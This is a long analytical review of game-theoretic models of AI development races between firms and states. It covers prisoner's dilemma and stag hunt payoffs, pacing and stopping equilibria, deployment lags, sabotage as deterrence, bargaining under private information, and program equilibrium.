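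Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a baseline country beats an accelerating one a quarter of the time. Let c be the loss each country expects from the added risk if either accelerates. If both choose baseline, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, which is better than 6 if c is 1 and worse if c is 3. If its rival accelerates, a country expects 6 − c by accelerating too and 4 − c by holding back, so accelerating is better whatever c is. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2. In general, the cutoff is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second and x is the baseline country's chance of beating an accelerating one. Despite its title, the report finds a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is small compared with the prize.

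In a variant, the countries fix their strategies at the start, but AGI takes an uncertain time to arrive and both earn money from lesser AI in the meantime. These earnings can make mutual restraint unstable. Suppose c = 3 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that nine rounds pass on average without it. If the country that accelerates alone earns 0.12 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, it earns an extra 1.08 on average, which exceeds the margin of 1 by which restraint was better. Commercial developers are probably more exposed to this than governments are, because their investors want revenue long before AGI.

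*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy, puts the estimated chance of catastrophe at the centre. If nobody builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, everyone gets 0. If both sides build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and whoever does so loses control of the system with probability q. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. A then gets:

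| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The 0.5 in the first column is 0.95 × 1 plus 0.05 × (−9). At a risk of 5%, A does better by building, whether B holds back (0.5 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.4). The same is true for B, so both build and get −0.45, although both would have preferred the 0 they get if both hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 20%, building alone gets A −1, so A prefers to hold back if B does. If B builds, A still prefers to build (−1.8 against −2.6). The higher risk alone has turned the game into a stag hunt.

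The switch comes at 10%, where the chance of the prize and the chance of catastrophe offset each other. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 1/(1 + k). The post is partly a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is correct only if k is 1, meaning that losing control of the future is as bad as winning it is good. If k is 99, a 1% risk is enough to deter.

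Even in the stag hunt, A holds back only if it is confident enough that B will too. With these payoffs, that confidence must be above (1 − q)/(9q), which is 81% when the risk q is 12%, 44% when it is 20% and 11% when it is 50%. When the risk is just above the cutoff, the players need so much confidence in each other that they are hardly better off than in a prisoner's dilemma.

The post argues that leading executives already see enough risk for cooperation to be possible, since Amodei and Musk have put it at 10% or more. But the model uses the same risk, q, whoever wins, and people who run AI companies tend to think their own company would be safer. Suppose A puts the risk at 5% if it wins and 20% if B wins. Building alone is still worth 0.5 to A. If B builds, A expects −1.05 from building too and −2.6 from standing aside. So A builds whatever B does, even though the average of its two estimates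 is above 10%.

Another problem, raised by a commenter, is that winning may be worth more to the person deciding than the example assumes. An ageing executive who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may assign a negative value, rather than zero, to a world without it.

### When a worse catastrophe changes nothing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I, and with probability π it works as intended and is worth V to the winner. Otherwise, both players lose D in a catastrophe. The first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so each player wants to be first whenever πV is greater than I.

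Let π be 0.8, I be 1 and V be 3. If D is 10, deploying is worth −0.6 and following is worth −2. If D is 100, deploying is worth −18.6 and following is worth −20. Deploying is better by 1.4 in both cases. A player will deploy once V passes 1.25 at either value of D, but deploying has positive value only once V passes 3.75 when D is 10, or 26.25 when D is 100. Tan calls the range of V where a player deploys despite a negative value the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

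He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike in a nuclear standoff survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0, and more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Waiting does not protect a developer in this way if its rival deploys.

Tan's logic is sound, but it doesn't settle whether danger can restrain a race, because he assumes that the rival will deploy. He says so when explaining why Abraham and colleagues get a different result. They model the choice before the race begins, while he models players who are already in it. In the worked example above, his assumption amounts to comparing only the last two rows, "both build" and "only B builds". The gap between them is 1 − q, however terrible the catastrophe is. The other models also compare the first two rows, where a worse catastrophe makes building alone less attractive and leaves mutual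 restraint at 0. Tan's result therefore explains why players in a stag hunt remain stuck once both are racing, but it gives no reason to think they could not have agreed beforehand.

The cancellation also applies only to the catastrophe's severity. A higher probability of catastrophe does restrain Tan's players somewhat, because it makes them less likely to collect the prize. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for deploying doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but both payoffs refer to the same moment, so they leave out the benefit of any safety work that a delay would allow. He leaves the value of waiting to later research, and models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let firms choose their speed at every date.

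When each player thinks its own methods are safer, the danger speeds up the race. Going first brings an extra benefit equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If D is 10 and a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, this benefit is 1. That covers the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified building AI partly by claiming that others would do it worse.

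One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If D is 10, the suicide region disappears when the loser receives 40% of the value, and if D is 100, the loser must receive about 49%. The other remedy is liability, which would make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm to everyone. Tan accepts that no court could collect after an extinction, but he argues that the threat of liability would still deter, because the failures that could end in extinction also cause smaller disasters that someone would have to pay for.

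### When holding back alone pays

In the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, a player that holds back against a racing rival does nothing to reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe.

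If two equally capable states that each want to win outright both race, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses while the other races, the risk falls by 2.7 percentage points, to 12.3%, but the pausing state's chance of a safe victory falls from 42.5% to 18.2%. Pausing is then worthwhile if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival is pausing too, a state's own pause removes the whole risk, and is worthwhile even if a catastrophe is only 1.6 times as bad.

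Two equal states will therefore race below 1.6, can agree to pause between 1.6 and 8.9, and would each pause regardless above 8.9. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then does less to secure victory.

A state with a large lead may prefer to be careful while the state behind it races, so a leader's restraint does not guarantee that its rival will follow. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same strategy, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because it would probably lose if it paused too. The laggard would also pause if it thought a catastrophe was four times as bad as victory is good.

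Under the model's moratorium, both states pause but one of them still goes on to win, safely and with all the benefits of victory. The thresholds therefore fit an agreement to develop AI very carefully better than they fit a ban, under which nobody would get those benefits.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the thresholds because governments now see losing control as more harmful than they used to. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risk. This evidence shows growing concern, but gives little indication of how much military or economic advantage those governments would give up. Tan predicts that even a real disaster short of extinction would not slow the race. Both could be partly right if the players are in a stag hunt, because growing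 alarm can then make a joint pause stable without giving a state that is already racing any reason to stop first.

### What decides whether risk deters

In all of these models, a player weighs how much of the prize it gives up by holding back against how much of the danger it removes. If a careless developer alone bore the damage, holding back would remove all of the danger it faced, and a worse accident would always deter it more. Ordinary product liability works roughly like this, and Tan's liability scheme tries to recreate it for AI. When everyone bears the damage, holding back removes the whole danger only if the rival also holds back. If the rival races, holding back removes none of the danger in the RAND and Tan models and a small part of it in Roussel and colleagues' model.

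The size of the prize is the other half of the comparison, and it is at least as uncertain as the danger. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival in every field and leave it with almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that such beliefs put the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but think that people may overestimate the benefits of racing. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This has no effect in a game with simultaneous moves, because B chooses without seeing what A does. In reality, B can see new data centres and models, so a country that races to protect itself may prompt its rival to race too.

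None of this establishes which game the developers are playing, because that depends on numbers that nobody has measured and that probably differ between players. The stag hunt fits players who think the danger is substantial whoever wins the race, but not executives who think it comes mostly from their rivals.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, approach the problem by asking which changes to a game would make companies more willing to cooperate. They treat it as cooperation when a company invests enough in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. With R (mutual cooperation), T (defecting alone) and P (mutual defection) as before, and S for the payoff from cooperating alone, a company that expects the other to cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

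pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Each of their five conditions changes one term in this inequality. The last column shows how much confidence A needs in B if the relevant payoff in the stag hunt at 20% risk improves by 0.5. Without any change, A needs 44% confidence.

| Condition | Change in the game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 44%, but A is more likely to have it |
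| Shared upside | R rises | 35% |
| Low exposure | S rises | 23% |
| Low advantage | T falls | 35% |
| Shared downside | P falls | 23% |

In this example, protecting whoever cooperates alone helps more than increasing the rewards of cooperation. The opposite is true near the 10% cutoff, where a company is still strongly tempted to race alone, because raising R or lowering T directly reduces that temptation.

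Most real measures change several terms at once. Askell and colleagues point out that regulation and liability make skimping on safety less profitable, whether one company does it or all do, so T and P both fall. Sharing the prize would raise S and lower T. Verification works mainly through trust. A worse catastrophe lowers S and T as well as P, so it is not purely a change in shared downside. The falls in S and P cancel out, leaving only the reduced temptation to race alone. This is why doubling the harm from catastrophe in the example, from −9 to −18, cuts the confidence needed from 44% to 22%.

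Askell and colleagues also question the assumption that the race has a single finish line. AI development may be an endless race to stay ahead, and in some industries companies that enter late do better than the pioneers. They expect one-shot games to make cooperation look harder than it is, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly. But if a sudden jump in progress put one company many years ahead of the rest, they think the problem would look more like a one-shot game.

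## Models in which developers respond to each other over time

A developer that slows down can watch its rivals for a few months and then speed up again. This is not possible in models where each developer chooses only once. It is possible in ordinary repeated games, but every round of those games is the same, while each advance in AI changes who is ahead and how dangerous the next step is. In several models from 2026, players can respond to each other as their situation changes.

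### Two firms and a moving safety line

The most fully developed of these models is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Drew Fudenberg, one of the economists behind the folk theorems, wrote with Andrew Koh in September 2026. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built and can resume at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the level that safety has reached, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, may rise as that firm moves further above the safety level.

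A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at rate r and count only their own losses from a disaster. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would find it easier to hold back.

Suppose two firms are level and exactly on the safety line. A firm that paces advances at speed g, so it gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time compared with racing. If both pace, each loses α on every unit it gives up and saves β on every unit its rival gives up. Joint pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), and it beats a race only if the hazard of racing is higher than that. A leader that paces while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)α, because the rival gives up nothing.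 These two amounts are the model's cutoffs, and with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they equal 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; the firms never pace for good |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing; racing in every situation no longer is |

If the hazard rises during a race, the effective hazard is the number to compare with the cutoffs. It is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the current level of safety, not on past actions. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit of time in the model does not correspond to any number of months or years.

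Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but each loses by slowing down if its rival races regardless. Fudenberg and Koh show this with r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the safety line at 0.2 and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay level because its own progress and its rival's cancel out, and it earns 0.150. Its payoff from that point on is weighted by 0.549. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too, which is worth 0.345 from that point and brings its total to 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

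If the rival instead slows down too once it has caught up, the later period is worth 0.4 and the leader's total rises to 0.370. Slowing therefore lowers the leader's total by about 1.5% if the rival doesn't respond and raises it by about 7% if it does. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of a response is above roughly 17%. This is again a stag hunt, but cooperation requires much less trust than in most of the one-shot examples.

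The leader's willingness to wait depends on how far ahead it is. With the same numbers but a lead of more than about 0.29, it would rather race forever than let its rival catch up, even if it were certain that the rival would then pace. Starting late also makes firms less willing to wait. Capability above the safety line stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms still bear the risk while they give up growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms will pause rather than race on only if safety catches up within about 0.12 units of time. The players best placed to pace are therefore close rivals who start before their capability goes far beyond what they can make safe.

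Faster safety work helps because firms that pace themselves then give up less growth. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But faster safety work never rules out a race. If the hazard grows with the distance above the line, a race is fairly harmless when safety almost keeps up, so the firms have less reason to end it. The model also treats g as given. In practice, the same companies pay for much of the safety research, and a race could draw people and computing power away from it, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their one-shot model.

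Patience matters less than in the ordinary repeated game. As long as each firm sees at once what the other does, cheating brings no quick profit that patience would have to outweigh. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't change the cutoffs, because the growth a firm gives up and the danger it avoids come at the same time. Patience favours pacing only when the hazard rises as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse dangers that come later.

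That is also why grim trigger adds so little here. When a race is a credible punishment, the threat of one can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing, which requires the hazard to be above the same lower cutoff as before. Below that cutoff, both firms want to race, so the threat does not deter them. Letting firms condition their choices on past behavior can also support a form of cooperation that is more dangerous than pacing. If profits grow fast enough with a firm's own capability, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety line than by pacing.

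### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a more capable model internally than any they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profit and risk. A firm that secretly races for L units of time builds a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival races in response, it can stop the lead from growing but cannot close it, because the cheater is already going at full speed.

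Take a constant hazard of 0.7, with r = 3 and the other values as before. Pacing is worth 0.4. Secret racing would be worth 0.455 if the rival never found out and 0.370 if it found out at once. Somewhere in between, cheating and complying are worth the same, and from the formula in the paper this happens at a lag of 0.20. At other hazards, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
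|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The last row has no limit because the danger alone keeps a firm on the safety line, even if its rival would never notice a breach. Patience makes longer lags tolerable. At a hazard of 0.7, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.32, because a more patient firm cares less about its head start and more about the race that follows.

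Both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, including the one in the last row. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the danger stays the same.

A firm can therefore gain by committing to show its internal progress before release, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more knowledge of capabilities usually made a race more dangerous, because teams choose only once and learning that a rival is close behind can only tempt them to cut safety further. When firms can react to each other, the same knowledge lets them respond early to a breach of an agreement, and the expectation of an early response deters the breach. Disclosure looks more useful for firms that already have an agreement than for firms that are simply competing.

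The assumption that an unreleased model brings neither profit nor danger is doubtful. A company that uses such a model to speed up its own research benefits immediately, and this would make secret racing more tempting than in the table. If the model could cause a disaster from inside the company, secret racing would be less tempting. Whether the tolerable lags are too long or too short depends on which effect is larger.

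### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which develops a technology at full speed until it stops. A firm that has stopped never restarts, because it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. The danger comes from advancing the technology rather than from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have built. The paper starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

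If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. At some point, further progress becomes too risky even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes past that point. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, which would stop one after another.

But the firms may stop very late. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially as the technology advances. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they build, they stop at a technology level of 1.0, and the chance of a disaster on the way is 22%. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they can go on to 3.5, and the chance of a disaster is 78%. The risk is this high even though both firms would stop at the same point and neither cheats or misunderstands the other.

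Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In the paper's main numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping without the rival ever learning of it is worth 0.74. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even though both firms would do better by stopping together. If it is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

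Fifteen units is a long time in a race where the average wait for a disaster is one unit. A firm is willing to stop first if there is at least about a 6% chance that its rival will learn that it has stopped before disaster strikes. Very poor monitoring is enough in this example because racing is so deadly and stopping together is so valuable.

This delay hides the fact that a firm has stopped, whereas the deployment lag in the other paper hides cheating. A firm that has stopped wants its rival to know and will help to prove it, for example by letting inspectors into its data centres, but a firm that is cheating will try to keep them out.

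Even when news travels fast, each firm would prefer to stop second, since it advances a little further in the meantime. The result is a war of attrition, in which both hold out in the hope that the other gives in. When news travels fast enough, they overshoot the point where they should have stopped by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each fear the other will never stop racing. In this case, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make the firms less likely to stop. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If the news takes 3 units of time to arrive on average, both can agree to stop at the same time, though racing is also an equilibrium. With an average delay of 1, they race in every equilibrium, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With a delay of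 0.5, stopping is possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore break up an agreement between firms that hardly trust each other, and a further improvement could restore it.

### States, sabotage and preemptive strikes

Governments can compete in ways that companies can't. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve when the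 model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology. These dangers could create conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation, which means keeping others from getting the most dangerous capabilities.

In the folk theorems, repetition makes cooperation possible, but it makes cooperation harder if a breakthrough can end the contest or if sabotage leaves the victim weaker in the next round. In these cases, as in the earlier example of a surprise dash, a longer future also raises the value of getting ahead early.

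Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. As in the one-shot models, the conclusion depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether AGI would be decisive. Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI will not overturn the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. If he is right, the loser of the race could still inflict unbearable damage on the winner, and both sides would have less reason to panic about coming second.

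Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could also deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made such an attempt, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying the data centres.

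Sabotage can stop a rival before it wins, which gives it a clear advantage as a punishment over the renewed racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Racing takes time to hurt a rival and is useless once the rival has won. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation survived only if a surprise dash had less than a 44% chance of success. If a dash would succeed 80% of the time without interference, sabotage that foiled just over 45% of attempts would bring the success rate below 44%, so the threat can work even if sabotage often fails. Stopping a reckless project also reduces the danger to everyone, whereas a renewed race increases it.

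A threat to resume racing is more credible, however, than a threat to bomb a data centre. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that discovers a breach does best by racing, whatever it believes its rival is still hiding, and a company can legally do so immediately. A state that bombs a data centre risks a war. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. He proposes mutual restraint instead.

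Mistakes also do much more harm when the punishment is sabotage. Two firms that race for a few months after a false alarm can go back to pacing, as in the short punishments that work best with unreliable evidence, but they cannot do so after one side has wrecked the other's infrastructure. A state can also use sabotage to gain an advantage when nobody has broken an agreement, as happens in Root's first game. A government that prepares attacks on its rival's data centres as a deterrent could use them this way too, and its rival cannot easily tell which it intends.

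It is hard to predict from payoffs alone how governments would behave under this pressure. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND developed to study when the competitors might resort to cyberattacks or force and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect that decision.

### Who should slow first

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. The follower's speed adds no danger because only the most capable system creates risk. The leader accepts the loss of its lead because it expects joint pacing afterwards. If the follower caught up more slowly, the leader would have less reason to wait. The leader does not always wait immediately. In one of the paper's examples, it races a little further before pausing.

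The opposite proposal is for the laggard to pause first. A country or company that cannot win has little to gain from chasing the leader, and the chase may make the leader cut corners. If the laggard pauses visibly, the leader can take more care with less risk of being overtaken.

With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe), the laggard can sometimes do better by pausing than by racing. Suppose there is a 20% risk of catastrophe if both sides race, and the laggard has a 10% chance of finishing first if catastrophe is avoided. Racing is then worth −2.44 to the laggard. Pausing means giving up any chance of winning, but if the leader uses the extra time to cut the risk to 10%, pausing is worth −1.8. Pausing is the better choice as long as the leader cuts the risk below 18%. But if the laggard considers the leader's victory as bad as a catastrophe, racing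 is worth −8.2 and pausing −9, so it will race for even a small chance of winning.

Whether the leader or the laggard should pause first depends on what they are competing for. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits indefinitely, so a leader that lets its rival catch up still has a good business. The argument that the laggard should pause first assumes that the race has an end, and that a leader that waits may lose everything. For this to work, the laggard has to accept that it will lose, even though sudden progress could still put it ahead, and trust the leader to use the larger lead for safety. The leader has to be able to verify that the laggard has paused. A short pause may also not be long enough to solve the safety problems that made it desirable.

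Slowing down first is unattractive for both the United States and China. American laboratories fear that China would draw level while they held back, which is what the leader accepts in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium. If China paused first, the United States would have the kind of lead that China has most reason to fear. If both slowed by the same proportion at the same time, neither would have to go first, but the one behind would have to accept staying behind.

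### More players, domestic politics and disagreement about the risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms, so the leader needs only one other firm to respond. With three firms, two that pace themselves achieve nothing if the third goes past the safety line, because the danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead. An agreement therefore has to include every firm that can reach the frontier. That group grows as followers race to catch up, as they are supposed to, and each new arrival has to decide whether to join. Open-weight releases make it cheaper to reach the frontier. *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms when everyone sees every stop at once, but if news is slow, a chain of firms each waiting for the one before it to stop could take a long time to halt.

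These models also treat each player as a single decision-maker. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, partly relaxes this assumption by separating governments from their AI industries. In the model, two states first decide how closely to supervise their own industries. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, they choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, even if it sincerely wants to. Domestic registers of computing power, licences and audits of facilities therefore become part of foreign policy. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. Each state may also fail to build this oversight because it doubts that the other will.

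In the same model, verification deters less cheating as AGI comes to look imminent, because fewer periods remain in which to punish a cheater. Fear of a shared catastrophe still deters some cheating, but a state that wants above all to be first needs another reason to comply. RAND suggests tying what each side receives after AGI to how it behaved before, and agreeing on this while ordinary punishment still works. This proposal faces the problem Powell described, because a winner that nobody can punish has no reason to keep such a promise.

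We can't infer who makes the decisions from domestic oversight, though. The models can represent pressure from lobbyists or a board as a high discount rate or a large prize for winning, but they can't represent an election or dismissal that replaces the decision-maker partway through an agreement.

The most serious omission from Fudenberg and Koh's models may be uncertainty and disagreement about the hazard. Suppose that one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, with the cutoffs still at 0.5 and 1. The second firm wants to race even if the first paces, so the two cannot reach an agreement. If the second firm instead puts the hazard at 0.6, they can agree, but only if each detects the other's breaches within 0.09 units of time. The more worried firm could tolerate a lag of 0.61, so the less worried firm determines the standard of verification that both have to meet.

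Developers would also have to agree on where the safety line is. In the model, it is a number that both firms can see at any time. Real developers have evaluations, which each designs and interprets differently, and a company convinced that its safety work is ahead of its models will see no reason to wait for other companies' safety work to catch up.

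## How AI could help or hinder bargaining and commitment

Companies or governments that would all gain from pacing can still fail to agree on it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two main reasons why rational states fight when both would prefer a settlement. One is the commitment problem that Powell later analysed. The other is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reason to bluff about it. He is less convinced by a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, because states can usually trade one issue for another or take turns. AI systems that inspect, negotiate and carry out agreements could ease both main problems, though some of the same abilities would create new ones.

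### Private information and bluffing

Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide a benefit worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. B is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60% chance, and A doesn't know which. A weak B accepts any offer of at least 0.2, because that is all it can expect from fighting. A strong B accepts nothing below 0.5. If A offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, which leaves A with 0.3 on average.

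If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth 0.6 to A, so A makes it and accepts a 40% risk of war. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. B can't remove the risk by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 0.5 instead of 0.2.

AI development leaves a lot of room for bluffing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, says that satellite images show roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs or what its models can do. Outsiders know even less when developers keep their best models internal. AI could reduce this uncertainty if, for example, a system that both sides trusted read a rival's confidential records and reported only one agreed fact.

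Better information can make war more or less likely. Suppose an AI-assisted estimate tells A whether B is weak or strong, and is right 80% of the time. A then makes the low offer only when the estimate is "weak", and the risk of war falls from 40% to 8%. But if A had originally put the chance of weakness at only 30%, it would have offered 0.5 without the estimate and avoided war. With the estimate, A would make the low offer whenever the result was "weak", which creates a 14% risk of war. The post expects transparency to reduce the risk of war on balance, but warns that a country might become more alarmed as it learns more about a rival's AI.

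Information also changes who gets what. In the second case, there was no risk of war to begin with, but a weak B still loses 0.3 if A can see its weakness. A company or country that is behind therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it isn't cheating.

### The cost of negotiating

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, divides the work of making a deal between AI developers into finding partners, bargaining over terms, and monitoring and enforcing the result. Finding partners takes almost no effort, because there are few developers and they know each other. AI could make bargaining much easier by drafting clauses, looking for loopholes and trying out thousands of packages of terms. This would matter most with many parties. If companies had to settle terms in pairs, five would need ten negotiations and twenty would need 190.

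Using AI to draft treaties faster would do little to stop parties from holding out for better terms. In Fearon's 1998 model of bargaining, agreement is delayed because each side waits for the other to concede, so the delay would be just as long if the treaty took no time to write.

AI could even make the terms harder to settle. Torges cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible fight over their shares straight away, while those who don't know have reason to explore options together. Developers today can hardly tell which technical standard or institution would favour them in ten years, so they care mostly about avoiding a disaster. If an AI system forecast how every clause would affect every party, they would know what to fight over. Torges concludes that today's developers may be better placed to settle some questions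 than their more capable successors. His argument is weaker for a pause, because the leader already knows that a freeze at today's level would suit it.

### Programs that can read each other

Unlike better information or easier drafting, computer programs might make a promise binding, because one program can read another before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Programs can be stored as files, so each one can read the other's text and compare it with its own. A player can therefore submit a program that paces if the two are identical and races otherwise.

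Take the original prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone pays 5, mutual pacing 3, mutual racing 1 and pacing alone 0. If A submits this matching program, B has the following options:

| B's program | What A's program does | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same matching program | Finds a match and paces | 3 |
| Always race | Finds a difference and races | 1 |
| Always pace | Finds a difference and races | 0 |

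B does best by submitting the same program, and so does A, so mutual pacing is an equilibrium even if they meet only once. The players don't need patience, because the punishment comes in the same round as the breach. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program to work that predates Tennenholtz's paper, by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Tennenholtz also proved a result similar to the folk theorem. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least its floor. Programs can therefore sustain unequal deals, such as the earlier one in which A races half the time. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. So programs can enforce a deal without repetition, but the players still have to choose which deal to enforce.

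The matching program also fails if the two texts differ even trivially. If B's programmers add one comment to the file, the texts no longer match and both sides race. Two developers that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate, even if both wanted to.

Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its text looks. One cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program can cooperate with each other, although it seems they should get stuck because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work showed both copies find the proof if they can search through long enough proofs.

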